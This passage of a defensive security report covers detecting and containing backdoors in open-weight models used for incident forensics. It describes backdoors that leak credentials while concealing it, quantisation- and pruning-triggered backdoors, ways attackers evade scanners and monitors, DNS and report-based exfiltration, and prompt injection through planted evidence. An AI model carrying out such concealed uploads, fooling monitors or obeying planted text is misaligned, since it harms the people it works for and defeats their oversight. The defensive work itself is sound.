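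None of these methods has a published success against an unknown trigger planted in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Microsoft's scanner may do worse on such triggers than on those planted in fine-tuning. In its fixed-payload tests, half the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, a far larger share than in Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments. The scanner also prompts the model with the markers that preceded the poisoned examples during fine-tuning, and no such markers would precede a poisoned web page. The openly released Gaperon models have known triggers from pretraining, so researchers could use them to test this.

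Attackers can read these papers and try to evade the methods they describe. Khilar defeated the weight-reading method completely, and Haselhorst and colleagues found in their own experiment that an attacker can at least weaken their signal. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test an attacker who trains against their scanner.

Khilar cites proofs that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who constructs a network's weights directly can hide a backdoor from any efficient test. The proofs cover particular kinds of network, and Khilar lists no large language models among them. Khilar also cites an opposing argument that an attacker who relies on poisoned training data can only plant triggers the model can learn, and that a defender with the weights could then reconstruct them. Neither the proofs nor this argument shows what a practical scanner would find in GLM-5.2.

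### What a clean scan is worth

Let p be the chance, before the scan, that the model has a backdoor. Let s be the scan's sensitivity, the share of backdoored models it detects, and f the share of clean models on which it raises a false alarm. The chance of a backdoor after a clean scan is then

p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

Suppose p, the chance of a backdoor before the scan, is 1 per cent and there are no false alarms. With Microsoft's sensitivity of 88 per cent, a clean scan lowers that chance to about 0.12 per cent. If the sensitivity on a much larger model were 30 per cent, a clean scan would lower it only to about 0.7 per cent.

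A second scan helps only if it can find what the first one missed. Passing two independent scans with 88 per cent sensitivity would lower the chance of a backdoor to about 0.015 per cent. But if both scans depend on the model having memorised the trigger, they will tend to miss the same backdoors, and the second may add almost nothing.

The false alarm rate hardly affects these figures, but it matters a great deal once a scan raises an alarm. Microsoft's scanner raised none on 13 clean models, but a scanner with a true rate of 21 per cent would still have about a 5 per cent chance of that result (0.79¹³ ≈ 0.05). At that rate, and with p still at 1 per cent, an alarm would mean only a 4 per cent chance of a backdoor. The team can learn more by testing the candidate trigger that the scanner reports. Some tools provide less useful evidence. For example, the scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors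 in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) rated clean models "suspicious" because it had found anomalies in them but no harmful action.

Nobody knows p for a new frontier-sized model, so the 1 per cent above is only an illustration. There is no confirmed case in a widely used model from which to calculate a rate, and p depends on who trained the model and who might want to deceive this team.

The sensitivity is unknown for a different reason. Researchers would need many backdoored models of the same size to measure it, with the kinds of trigger and payload a real attacker would choose. Jane Street apparently used 20,000 GPU hours on its three large models, according to zxsimon. At that rate, ten such models would keep an eight-GPU server busy for almost a year. Even if a scanner found all ten, its true sensitivity could be as low as 74 per cent, and the result would apply only to similar backdoors. Most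 response teams could not afford this experiment, though a government institute could.

### An hour, a day or longer

A team with the model already running can do the first step of Microsoft's scan within an hour. At 500 tokens per output and 1,000 tokens a second, all 510 outputs would take a little over four minutes. The team can then look for odd strings that keep recurring and search the incident logs for them. Some of the scan's settings make the model's choices much more random, and *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) notes that this kind of sampling could expose SilentCall, a backdoor triggered by the date. An odd string that appears in both the outputs and the logs would be a good reason to switch models, but finding none would be very weak evidence that the model is clean.

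A day may be enough for the full scan if somebody has already adapted the code to the model. The scan needs attention weights, which fast serving software normally doesn't provide. A day also leaves time to check the converted copy against Z.ai's original weights, if the team has both on disk.

The team has to do the remaining work before an incident, including training a matched reference model, making clean fine-tunes, building and calibrating a probe, and planting test backdoors to measure how many a scanner finds. It should store the results with the hashes of the files it tested, because a later conversion or update would need a new scan.

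## What quantising, fine-tuning and pruning do to a hidden behaviour

Responders rarely run a model exactly as its developer released it. Hugging Face, for example, ran NVIDIA's four-bit quantised version of GLM-5.2. Another team might fine-tune the model on its own log formats, or download a pruned version that fits on fewer processors. Each of these operations changes the weights, so it could remove a backdoor, leave it in place or introduce a new one. Researchers have produced examples of all three outcomes, mostly in models with fewer than ten billion parameters.

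### Quantising a model that already has a backdoor

A backdoor usually survives quantisation, even though quantisation changes most weights slightly. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in five models with seven to nine billion parameters, using triggers that made the models comply with harmful requests. The triggers worked 65 per cent of the time on average before quantisation and 52 per cent after four-bit quantisation. The rate fell from 30 to 13 per cent in Gemma-2-9B but hardly changed in Qwen3-8B.

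*TrojanMaxxing* (2026) reports that in models that read images, quantisation either left the backdoor working or ruined the model's ordinary output. One backdoor worked 96 per cent of the time at four bits and not at all at eight, so coarser rounding isn't necessarily more likely to break a backdoor.

Quantisation can also interfere with defences. In the *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) benchmark, every defence failed after eight-bit quantisation, while the backdoors still worked more than 99 per cent of the time. A scanner developed on full-precision weights may therefore not work on a compressed build.

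### Behaviours that appear only after quantisation

Many sets of full-precision weights round to the same quantised weights. An attacker can exploit this by publishing a model that behaves normally at full precision but maliciously once quantised, even if the person who quantises it is honest.

*Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues, 2026) describes two models with backdoors triggered by quantisation. Both translated military messages from English to Ukrainian. At 16 bits, neither model swapped friend and enemy. At four bits, one swapped them 82 per cent of the time and the other 85 per cent. The second model's general translation score fell only from 33.4 to 31.3, so an ordinary quality check might have missed the problem. The models had just over a billion parameters each, and the researchers generated the messages from templates, which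 may have made the swaps easier to learn.

How often the hidden behaviour appeared after quantisation depended on the exact format, not just the number of bits. In a test of attacks prepared for eight-bit quantisation, one translation model swapped 84 per cent of the terms at eight bits, 46 per cent in the four-bit format NF4, and 5 per cent in two other four-bit formats. An attacker who guesses the wrong format may therefore fail, but popular formats are easy to guess. Dardini and colleagues did not test NVFP4, the format of the GLM-5.2 builds.

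A defender with both versions of a model may be able to repair the quantised one. Seo, Park and Park (2026), in *ReQOR*, give each part of the network the same input at full and reduced precision and record how the outputs differ. They then find the main directions of those differences and restore the full-precision result along them:

f\*(z) = f_Q(z) + (f_F(z) − f_Q(z))P

Here z is the input, f_Q and f_F are the quantised and full-precision versions of that part, and P keeps only the chosen directions. In one attack on Gemma-2-2B, quantisation raised compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 92 per cent, and the repair brought it back to 0. The method treats the full-precision model as sound, so it probably wouldn't remove a backdoor that already works at full precision. The experiments used models of up to about three billion parameters.

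Finding nothing wrong in the original weights is therefore only weak evidence that a four-bit build is safe. Comparing the build with the original wouldn't help either, because a faithful conversion of malicious weights would pass. But a behaviour triggered by quantisation alone needs no secret phrase, so ordinary tests of the four-bit build have a good chance of exposing it. For example, if the build leaves addresses out of every summary, a rehearsal on an old incident should show that.

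A more careful attacker could use the kind of backdoor described in *All-in-One* (2026), which a trigger can activate only after somebody has altered the model, for example by pruning it. Ordinary tests would probably miss such a backdoor both before and after the alteration.

### Fine-tuning for ordinary work

When Hubinger and colleagues published *Sleeper Agents* in 2024, the evidence suggested that further training could leave a backdoor largely intact. Newer experiments show that further training often weakens backdoors, but unpredictably.

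In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in three coding agents with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. A trigger comment in the code made the agents upload a file of credentials to an attacker. They then fine-tuned the agents on harmless coding tasks, as an unsuspecting developer might. After 3,000 updates, the trigger's success rate had fallen, with fluctuations, from 100 per cent to 8, 20 and 7 per cent, respectively. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the agents for solving tasks, then left the rates at 7, 20 and 8 per cent. Each figure comes from 100 trials, so the one-point changes mean little.

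An attacker can prepare a backdoor to survive further training. Zhan and colleagues gave the backdoored models extra training before release, to strengthen the backdoor and make it more compatible with harmless fine-tuning. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the trigger then worked 74 per cent of the time after fine-tuning and 76 per cent after reinforcement learning. In the largest model, the trigger's final success rate was 36 per cent, but planting the backdoor had also cut the share of coding tasks the model solved from 34 per cent to under 7 per cent, a drop that a buyer would have noticed by comparing it with the clean model.

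Fine-tuning can also activate a hidden behaviour. *Subliminal Corruption* (2025) summarises work by Gloaguen and colleagues on backdoors that stay hidden in a base model until a user fine-tunes it on harmless data. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) shows that a malicious LoRA adapter, a small add-on to a model, can compromise a trusted model even if the attacker doesn't know how the victim will quantise it. A team that downloads an adapter for malware analysis therefore has to trust the adapter's author as well as the model's developer.

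### Targeted latent adversarial training

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't train against it directly. Targeted latent adversarial training looks instead for a small change to the model's activations that produces the bad behaviour, then trains the model to behave well despite that change. For a prompt x with a good answer y and a bad answer ỹ, the two steps are:

1. Choose δ, within a size limit, to minimise L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ).
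2. Adjust the weights to minimise L(g(f(x) + δ), y).

In these formulas, f is the part of the model before the change, g is the rest, and L is the training loss, which is low when the model is likely to give the specified answer.

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested the method on five models with triggers that produced harmful answers. A separate model scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores. With one trigger, the score was −7.0 before any treatment, −1.3 after ordinary training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 2.8 when the researchers added latent adversarial training. General knowledge scores fell by less than one percentage point.

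The researchers overstate their result when they suggest that the method solves the sleeper-agent problem. One of the five models scored only about 0 with its trigger present, compared with 3.9 without it, so some of the bad behaviour probably remained. The method also needs examples that resemble the payload. For forensic work, a team could pair complete log summaries with copies that leave out an address, though nobody seems to have tested this.

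### Planting a known backdoor to displace an unknown one

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested a method for removing a backdoor without knowing its payload. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, in the hope that this also removes the original backdoor.

All the experiments used Qwen3-8B as an agent with access to tools such as files, email and banking. Each trigger was a city, a range of network addresses, the language of the request or a formal style. Payloads included deleting a folder of access keys, emailing an outsider and transferring money. The training data contained equal numbers of normal and poisoned transcripts, which the researchers made with other language models.

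The defensive backdoor took hold in 100 of 115 experiments. The outcomes for the original backdoor in those 100 were:

| Outcome after planting the defensive backdoor | Cases |
|---|---|
| Erased: the trigger produced the payload less than 5 per cent of the time | 56 |
| Rerouted: the model still recognised the trigger but no longer carried out the original payload | 19 |
| Partly survived | 10 |
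| Persisted | 15 |

In 8 of the 19 rerouted cases, the original trigger set off the defensive backdoor's action at least half the time, so a defender would need to make that action harmless.

The next step, training the model to ignore the defensive trigger, removed almost all the remaining backdoors. When the model learned to continue with the user's task, the original payload's rate fell below 5 per cent in 21 of 22 cases. Most of these cases involved backdoors that had not fully persisted through the previous step, so this figure may somewhat overstate the method's success. In models with two to four original backdoors, planting a defensive one erased only 36 per cent of the original ones.

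The source of the poisoned transcripts also affected whether a backdoor survived. The researchers retrained five durable backdoors using transcripts from a different model. The new versions worked just as well at first, but the defensive backdoor erased four of the five. How well a trigger works at first is therefore a poor guide to whether it will last. The study doesn't show how quickly each backdoor faded, because it compared results after a fixed two passes through the training data.

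Real backdoors may be harder to remove than the ones Huang and colleagues tested. They trained the model to announce when it detected a trigger, which a real attacker would avoid. Triggers of the same type shared an announcement, which may explain why an original backdoor never persisted when the defensive trigger was of the same type. In addition, the network-address trigger was the user's own address, given in the agent's instructions, rather than an address in evidence the agent was reading.

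Since 2024, researchers have learned to remove many of the backdoors they plant in small models, using methods that don't require the trigger. Because they know the trigger, they can try it afterwards to confirm the removal. A response team can't do that with an unknown backdoor. The tested models are also still far smaller than GLM-5.2. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), a study from October, used models with four billion parameters.

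### Pruning

Pruning removes weights, neurons or larger parts of a model to save memory. In Li and colleagues' comparison, an ordinary pruning method reduced the triggers' average success from 65 to 30 per cent but also damaged the models' performance on normal tasks. Their own method first searches for strings that make the model comply with harmful requests, then weakens the neurons that respond to those strings, about 0.1 per cent of the total. This reduced average success to 3 per cent, and from 57 to 7 per cent in a 70-billion-parameter model. But the search tests for harmful compliance, so it probably wouldn't find a trigger that makes a model omit evidence.

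Whether pruning removes a backdoor also depends on where the backdoor is. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) found that pruning did not reliably remove one from the embedding layer, where a model turns tokens into numbers. Pruning can also activate a hidden behaviour, as *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) showed on five models with three pruning methods.

### Two altered builds of GLM-5.2

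The four-bit builds from NVIDIA and Mapika compress GLM-5.2's experts but leave the attention layers at higher precision. On five benchmarks in Mapika's *GLM 5.2 NVFP4* model card, the four-bit version scored between 2.2 points lower and 0.2 points higher than the original. These scores are good evidence that the build keeps most of the model's general ability, but they are not evidence about hidden behaviour, because the compromised translation model also lost only about two points.

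The account tattrongvu hosts a smaller package, GLM-5.2-NVFP4-REAP50. *How to Score Experts for One-Shot MoE Expert Pruning* (2026) indicates that REAP is a method for pruning experts, and the 50 presumably means that half of them were removed. If so, the build should have little more than half of GLM-5.2's parameters. But its model card is a copy of NVIDIA's, which gives the full 753 billion, doesn't mention pruning, and lists benchmark results for the unpruned build. A team can count the experts listed in the weight files to see how many remain, but the card has no information about how well the pruned model works.

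Pruning experts changes a model more than rounding their weights does. It disrupts the router, which chooses experts for each token, and weakens whatever abilities the missing experts carried, according to *Shape Mutating Expert Compression* (2026). If the people who pruned the model judged the experts on text without any malware, they could have removed the experts most useful to a responder. *RAZOR* (2026) warns that safety-related behaviour can change even when overall task scores hold up, and *SafeStart* (2026) cites evidence that compressing mixture-of-experts models makes them less safe.

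Pruning rarely used experts might remove a backdoor that relied on them, but a backdoor in the attention layers would probably survive. Nobody appears to have tested this on GLM-5.2.

| Result for Z.ai's original | What to assume about a four-bit build | What to assume about the half-pruned build |
|---|---|---|
| Good benchmark scores | Probably similar | Unknown until tested |
| A trigger that works | It still works | It may still work |
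| No backdoor found | Quantisation could activate one, or the packager could have added one | Pruning or quantisation could activate one, or the packager could have added one |

Third parties also publish versions of open-weight models with refusals removed. A responder may want one when a model keeps refusing their requests, but using it means trusting one more unknown party that has changed the weights. Comparing the modified weights with the originals will show many differences, and the team will have no easy way to tell whether the changes do anything besides remove refusals.

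### Testing the build that will run

A team should test the exact build it will run, and retest it after every change. That build is often easier to test than the original. For example, a four-bit build of GLM-5.2 fits on a server with eight H200 processors, but the 16-bit weights don't.

The build includes any adapter and the settings of the serving software. For example, NVIDIA's launch command for vLLM sets it to store the model's working record of the conversation at eight bits, but its command for SGLang doesn't specify a precision for that record. The same weight files could therefore behave slightly differently on the two servers.

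The team should keep its rehearsal incident, expected findings and scanning scripts ready to reuse. If a processor fails during an attack and responders switch to a smaller build of the model, they need to repeat the rehearsal on that build before relying on its findings.

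## Limiting what the model can reach and run

Testing a build can't rule out a backdoor, so a team should also limit the damage a triggered model could do. Restricting the model's access to the network, evidence, credentials and tools works even if nobody knows the trigger. It also helps when the weights are sound and the harmful instruction comes from text an intruder wrote into a log.

### SilentCall

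*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, September 2026) described agents that stole credentials without telling their users. The agents were fine-tuned versions of two small open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B.

The researchers generated artificial conversations in which an assistant did software-engineering tasks by running shell commands. They used 3,181 of these for training and made two versions of each. In the benign version, the system message, which gives the model background before the user's request, had a date before 2026. In the poisoned version, the year was 2026, and the assistant ran an extra command that collected the machine's environment variables and uploaded them to an outside storage account. Environment variables are settings that programs read when they start, often including passwords and keys.

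The researchers left the assistant's replies unchanged, so no reply mentioned the upload. Training took about half an hour on four graphics processors.

On 1,000 new requests dated 2026, each agent added the upload at least 99.6 per cent of the time, compared with at most 0.6 per cent when the same requests had earlier dates. At least 95 per cent of the uploads accompanied the command the user wanted. The researchers searched the replies for the payload's signature and found no mention of the uploads, though they might have missed a vague one. But when they showed the original model the same command and its result, it mentioned the upload in over 90 per cent of its replies. The agents had therefore learned from the examples alone not to mention the upload, with no reward for concealing it.

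In 161 training runs on the smaller model, fewer than 750 poisoned examples never produced the backdoor, whatever their share of the data. The backdoor usually stayed hidden only if there were at least as many benign examples as poisoned ones. Otherwise, most of the backdoored models also uploaded credentials in response to ordinary requests, which would make them easy to catch.

The study covers one payload, one trigger and two sizes of one model family. A responder could put a false date in the system message, which would probably keep this backdoor inactive. But incident logs contain many dates, and the researchers didn't test whether one of those dates would also activate it.

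### Four ways to detect the backdoor

Pallakonda and colleagues tested four detection methods. For each poisoned model, they also trained a benign one for comparison, using the same conversations without the poisoned versions.

| Method | What the defender needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Check each tool call before it runs | The tool calls | Caught every upload; flagged 1.73 per cent of legitimate calls |
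| Sample the model at high temperature | The weights and a way to recognise a bad call | Uploads on 2.1 to 4.1 per cent of ordinary requests; none from the benign twins |
| Compare the weights with the base model's | The base model and the training recipe | Poisoned weights had moved 1.5 to 2.2 times as far as the twin's |
| Run safety and factuality benchmarks | The benchmarks and the training recipe | Did not separate poisoned models from benign ones |

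Anyone who runs an agent can check its tool calls, but sampling requires the weights, which a team using an open-weight model already has. Raising the temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are, made the poisoned models occasionally produce the upload without the trigger. The researchers flagged a model if this happened in more than 0.5 per cent of 3,000 attempts. At 500 tokens per attempt and 1,000 tokens a second, the test would take 25 minutes. The researchers could recognise the upload because they had planted it. A team that doesn't know the payload could look for any unexpected attempt to use the network, but nobody has measured how well that works.

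Comparing the weights is much harder for an outsider, who can't train a benign twin of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai hasn't released its training data. The experiment also had only one benign twin of each size, so it doesn't show how much two benign models might differ. The benchmarks failed because, like other ordinary tests, they didn't include the trigger.

### A separate machine with no egress

The model should run on its own machine, called an inference host. A second machine, the workspace, should hold the evidence and run any tools. The inference host should accept requests only from the workspace and never open a connection itself. Neither machine should be able to reach the internet or the production network. Separating the two machines also lets the team wipe the workspace without reloading hundreds of gigabytes of weights.

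This layer stops a model from sending secrets out over the network and stops an outsider from sending it commands. SilentCall's upload would fail, and the firewall would record the attempt. An isolated machine has almost no legitimate need to contact the internet, so a single blocked connection is a strong warning. Usage reporting in the serving software would trigger the same warning, so the team should turn it off first.

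Blocking web traffic is not enough, because a sandbox can still leak data through DNS queries, the lookups that turn a website's name into a network address. SANS Internet Storm Center describes a demonstration by the security company Check Point, which found that ChatGPT's code sandbox blocked web requests but allowed DNS queries. Check Point's researchers encoded user data in the names they looked up, and also used the lookups to send commands in and get results back. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 20 February 2026, and there was no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

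A rented server may also have a metadata service, which gives programs information about the machine and sometimes working credentials. A sandbox with access to a package proxy is not isolated, as the escape OpenAI reported in July showed. The team should install all software from its offline copy before the evidence arrives.

A team can check the isolation in a few minutes by trying, from inside each machine, to open a website, look up a domain name, reach the metadata service and connect to a production server. Every attempt should fail and appear in the firewall's log. The team should repeat these checks whenever the network changes.

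Some information still has to leave, because people need to read the findings. If the model writes its report as a web page, it could include a remote image with a secret encoded in the image's address. The responder's browser would then send the secret out when it opened the report. Exporting the report as plain text prevents this, but a model could still leak secrets more slowly by encoding them in its choice of words.

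### Read-only evidence and dead credentials

The team should give the model a copy of the evidence, mounted read-only so that the operating system blocks changes. They should hash the originals and store them where the model's workspace can't reach them. This stops the model from altering or destroying evidence, but not from leaking or misreporting what it reads.

Before the analysis starts, the team should use its own inventory to revoke every credential that the compromised machines held, so that a leaked one can do little harm. A list produced by the model might be incomplete, and it would come too late because the model would already have read the credentials. Revoking this many at once can interrupt services, so some teams will have to replace the ones that grant the most access first.

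The team may not have the authority to revoke other secrets, such as customers' passwords. Ordinary scanning software can find secrets in recognisable formats and replace each with a label. If the same secret always gets the same label, the model can still trace where the intruder used it. But scanning misses encoded secrets, as it did at Hugging Face in July, so the team should scan again after each decoding step.

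The workspace shouldn't contain any live credentials of its own either. SilentCall's payload took environment variables from the machine where the agent worked, so removing secrets from the evidence the agent was reading would not have stopped it. If the environment variables had been empty, the payload would have found nothing worth stealing.

### A short list of tools and a disposable workspace

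A shell lets an agent run almost any program on a machine. It is safer to give the agent a few tools that each accept only certain kinds of input, such as a file name and a search term. SilentCall's agents could upload credentials because they had a shell. An agent that could only search logs and decode files could still write the upload command but would have no way to run it.

The list should contain permitted tools rather than forbidden ones. Valhuntir, a platform for forensic agents, uses both approaches, according to its design document, *Architecture*. Its agents can run only 31 catalogued tools on Windows, but on Linux they can run anything except about ten forbidden programs. The Linux list targets destructive commands, so it might not block an upload.

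Valhuntir also has a kernel sandbox, which uses the core of the operating system to restrict what a program can access. The sandbox applies only when the agent runs in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software, so a team that connects an open-weight model through other software would have to provide its own.

Safeguards of this kind have had some adversarial testing. SANS, a security-training organisation, ran a contest for forensic agents from April to June 2026. It received 291 entries, and 90 incident responders served as judges. The judges tried to make the agents alter the evidence, reach files outside their permitted folders, and run injected commands. SANS reports that nearly every serious entry enforced read-only access through its design instead of relying on instructions to the model. The fifth-placed agent refused all 14 attempts at tampering.

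SANS is too generous in calling this a "solved-problem milestone", because one of the winners found two security bugs in its own safeguards and SANS describes no test in which the model itself had a backdoor.

Mulder, the agent that won, shows both good and weak containment. It has no shell, and its more than 140 operations all have fixed input types. It mounts the evidence as read-only and disables the agent's built-in tools for files and the web. But its standard launch command starts the container in privileged mode, which gives programs inside it nearly the same powers as the host machine's administrator. The command also passes the container an API key as an environment variable. A team should run Mulder in a disposable virtual machine and leave out the key if the model is local.

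The virtual machine also protects against malicious files in the evidence. Forensic tools have to open files that an intruder made, and a malformed file can exploit a bug in the tool. If the team creates a fresh workspace for each case and deletes it afterwards, malware or altered settings can't carry over to the next investigation. The agent's long-term memory also needs to be cleared after each case, because text that an intruder planted in one case could otherwise influence another.

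### Logs and human approval

SilentCall's agents never mentioned the upload, so a user could have learned of it only from a record of the tool calls. The software that passes calls to the tools should make this record and immediately send it to a third machine that the agent can't access.

The log should also reveal later changes. A common method computes a hash for each entry:

hₙ = SHA-256(hₙ₋₁ ‖ eₙ)

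Here eₙ is the new entry, hₙ₋₁ is the previous hash, and ‖ joins the two. Changing an old entry changes every hash after it. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute them all, so the team should regularly copy the latest hash to a place the log machine can't alter.

This layer lets the team find out what the agent did, but it doesn't prevent an attack. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other government agencies, describes what can happen without it. An organisation lets an agent install security patches and gives it broad permission to write files. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, because its permissions allow it.

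Human approval is best kept for steps that can't be undone, such as deleting data, wiping a machine or sending material outside, because approving every tool call isn't practical. In one case with 11 computers and 120 gigabytes of evidence, Mulder made 1,508 tool calls in 336 minutes, or about one every 13 seconds. Pallakonda and colleagues note that users who start by reviewing each call tend to switch to automatic approval once the agent has been right for a while.

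The person approving a step should see the exact command and its target, taken from the software that will run it, because the agent's own description isn't a reliable substitute.

### Three grades of use

How much containment a team needs depends mainly on what the model can do. In *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence*, Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026) distinguish four roles for a model, from translating an examiner's requests into commands to running a whole investigation. They argue that the severity of an attack depends on the permitted actions, because a read-only model can only produce wrong conclusions, while one that can write files, run programs or use the network can also affect the examiner's systems.

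| | Reads and writes text | Runs analysis tools | Can change production systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Summarising a log | Searching disk images, decoding traffic | Revoking access, shutting down machines |
| Network | No egress | No egress from either machine | A connection to one control service |
| Evidence | Copied text | Read-only copy | Read-only copy |
| Credentials | Revoked or replaced with labels | The same, with none in the workspace | The same; only the control service holds live ones |
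| Tools | None | A short list, without a shell | A fixed menu of actions |
| Workspace | Not needed | Disposable | Disposable |
| Logs | All prompts and replies | Also every tool call | Also every approval and its result |
| Human approval | Before anyone acts on a finding | Also before files leave the workspace | Also before any irreversible action |
| Worst remaining harm | A false report | A false report | A false report, or a harmful action that looks justified |

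A model that can only read and write text is the easiest to contain, and it can still do a lot of useful work. The containment fails if a responder pastes the model's output into a terminal without reading it, because the responder then runs whatever commands the model produces.

A model is much more useful on a large case if it can run analysis tools. Hugging Face's July analysis used agents that probably ran such tools, though its disclosure doesn't list them. With all the layers of restriction in place, a model whose backdoor was triggered could waste time or ruin its own workspace, but it would have great difficulty affecting anything else.

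A sandbox can't contain an action meant to change something outside it, so the model should never hold the credentials for actions on production systems. Instead, it can send requests to a control service, a small conventional program that offers a few actions, such as suspending an account or disconnecting a machine. The service should check permissions on every request and limit the number of actions per hour, so that a faulty model can't disconnect the whole company.

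Waiting for a person's approval gives an intruder more time to act. On the busiest day of the July intrusion, the intruder averaged about five actions a minute, so a five-minute wait would have allowed roughly 27 more. A team could reasonably let the service take a few reversible actions without approval, such as disconnecting one employee's laptop. Even these can do harm if a compromised model chooses the target, for example by suspending the account of the responder closest to finding the intruder.

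The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors recommend using agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive material. Taken literally, this would rule out most forensic work. The advice is sound for production access, but seems too strict for an agent that has no network connection and only credentials that no longer work. Giving an externally trained model direct control over production is rarely worth the risk, because a responder or an ordinary script can revoke a key almost as quickly once the analysis is done.

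### What a runtime monitor would cost

A team that lets a model run tools can add a monitor that checks each tool call before it runs. The monitor in the SilentCall study has two stages. First, a 66-million-parameter classifier labels each call safe, warning or critical in about 4 milliseconds. If the label is critical, a larger model, Qwen3.5-2B, reads the conversation and judges whether the user's request justified the call.

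Pallakonda and colleagues tested the monitor on 10,007 shell commands, of which 3,181 were malicious. The classifier marked every malicious command as critical, but it also marked 1,116 of the 6,826 legitimate ones (16.35 per cent) as critical. The judge reduced this false-alarm rate to 1.73 per cent. The monitor added an average of 520 milliseconds per call.

Suppose an investigation makes 20,000 legitimate tool calls:

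- False alarms: 20,000 × 0.0173 = 346
- Added time: 20,000 × 0.52 seconds = 10,400 seconds, or about 2.9 hours if the calls run in sequence

A person spending one minute on each false alarm would need almost six hours to review them all. Ten agents in parallel, each with its own monitor, would cut the added time to about 17 minutes but leave the same amount of reviewing. For a case the size of Mulder's, with 1,508 calls, the monitor would add 13 minutes and about 26 false alarms, which is easily manageable.

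The average delay depends on how many calls go to the judge, which takes about 1.2 seconds per call. Almost a third of the test commands were malicious, far more than in normal use. If all 20,000 calls were legitimate and the classifier sent 16.35 per cent of them to the judge, the judge would add about 1.1 hours in total, compared with 6.7 hours if the classifier sent every call.

The false-alarm rate for forensic work would probably fall between these two figures, because responders search for passwords, open malware and inspect other users' files, which looks more suspicious than what a software engineer does. Even in the software-engineering test, the classifier wrongly flagged harmless diagnostic commands, including one that lists the files a program has open. The rate could therefore be well above 1.73 per cent, and a team should measure it on commands from an old incident.

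The detection rate also shows only that the monitor consistently recognises one payload, because all 3,181 malicious commands were the same upload in different conversations. The classifier had not seen that payload in training, which is encouraging, but the study doesn't show how many others it would catch.

A smaller judge, Qwen3.5-0.8B, let two uploads through. In both cases the user had been asking about credentials for the same storage service, so the upload seemed to fit the task. This kind of mistake is more likely in incident response, where stolen credentials are a normal subject. A judge's settings also affect its accuracy. In an earlier test, a judge run at a higher temperature caught only 73 per cent of the uploads and flagged 29 per cent of legitimate calls.

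OpenAI's gpt-5-nano, a hosted judge, had a lower false-alarm rate of 0.67 per cent, but it took almost four times as long. Using it would also mean sending the conversation, including evidence, outside the organisation, so an isolated team needs a local judge.

A monitor is most useful when an agent has a shell or can reach other systems. If the agent has only a few read-only tools and no network connection, it can make few harmful calls for a monitor to catch, and the team may reasonably skip the monitor during an emergency.

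### Instructions hidden in evidence

The same layers limit prompt injection, because they restrict actions regardless of what caused them. For example, a firewall blocks an upload whether poisoned weights or a sentence in a log caused it.

Breitinger and colleagues demonstrated three attacks on a forensic agent, using only text planted on a seized device. One changed the agent's conclusion, another wrote a file of the attacker's choosing to the analyst's computer, and the third caused outgoing network traffic, which could warn a suspect that the investigation had begun. A disposable workspace would confine the file, and blocking outgoing connections would stop the traffic, but neither measure would correct the agent's conclusion.

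The person reading the same evidence may never see the planted text. For example, white letters on a white background are invisible on screen but appear normally in the extracted text that the model reads. Text that nobody planted can also mislead the model. According to SANS, the July logs were full of the intruding agent's monologues. A model could mistake their passages about goals and next steps for its own instructions.

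Some defences try to stop the model from obeying planted text. One marks everything from an untrusted source so that the model can tell it apart from the user's request. Breitinger and colleagues report that in earlier work this reduced successful attacks from over 50 per cent to under 2 per cent, though an attacker who knows the marking can imitate it. Other defences look for instructions, so they miss a planted falsehood that contains none, such as a note claiming that an administrator had approved a login. Valhuntir labels tool output as possibly untrusted, but relies mainly on human review.

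CAISI hijacked GLM-5.2 with tailored attacks, so a team should assume that a determined intruder could too. An injection could also manipulate the monitor, because the judge in the SilentCall study reads the conversation, which in forensic work would include the intruder's text. Showing the judge only the responder's request and the proposed call would avoid this, but the judge would probably raise more false alarms with less context.

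### A false report

None of these layers can stop a model from giving a false or incomplete report that a person believes, because the report has to leave the workspace to be useful. Even a complete log of tool calls may not reveal an omission, since the agent may have opened the right file without reporting what was in it.

Breitinger and colleagues point to automation bias, people's tendency to check an automated result less carefully than their own work. Because of this bias, an attacker needs only a report that a tired responder would accept, even if it wouldn't survive close examination. Strong containment might make this worse if responders assume that a model that can't do any damage must also be reliable.

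A team can rely less on the model's report by rebuilding more of its systems than the report indicates is necessary. According to SANS, Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean images because its responders couldn't tell scattered benchmark code from real rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence. A broad rebuild can remove an intruder from machines missing from the report, but stolen credentials that still work have to be replaced separately.

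## Checking the model's findings against the evidence

Even a perfect sandbox lets the model's report out, so responders have to check its findings against the evidence. They can't tell from the report alone whether an omission was deliberate, and ordinary mistakes are common enough that a deliberate omission could easily pass for one.

### How much models miss

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) provide the most relevant measurements in *APTInvestBench*. They generated realistic logs from published reports on 56 attacks by persistent intruders, and tested eleven models on ten of these attacks. Each model started with three leads, two of them false, then searched the logs and wrote a report citing individual records. Fixed rules specified which combinations of records would prove each of the intruder's actions.

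On average, the models retrieved enough evidence to prove 44.3 per cent of the provable actions but cited enough for only 25.0 per cent. The best models search much better than average. With all the logs available, GPT-6 Astra retrieved enough evidence for 80.3 per cent of the actions.

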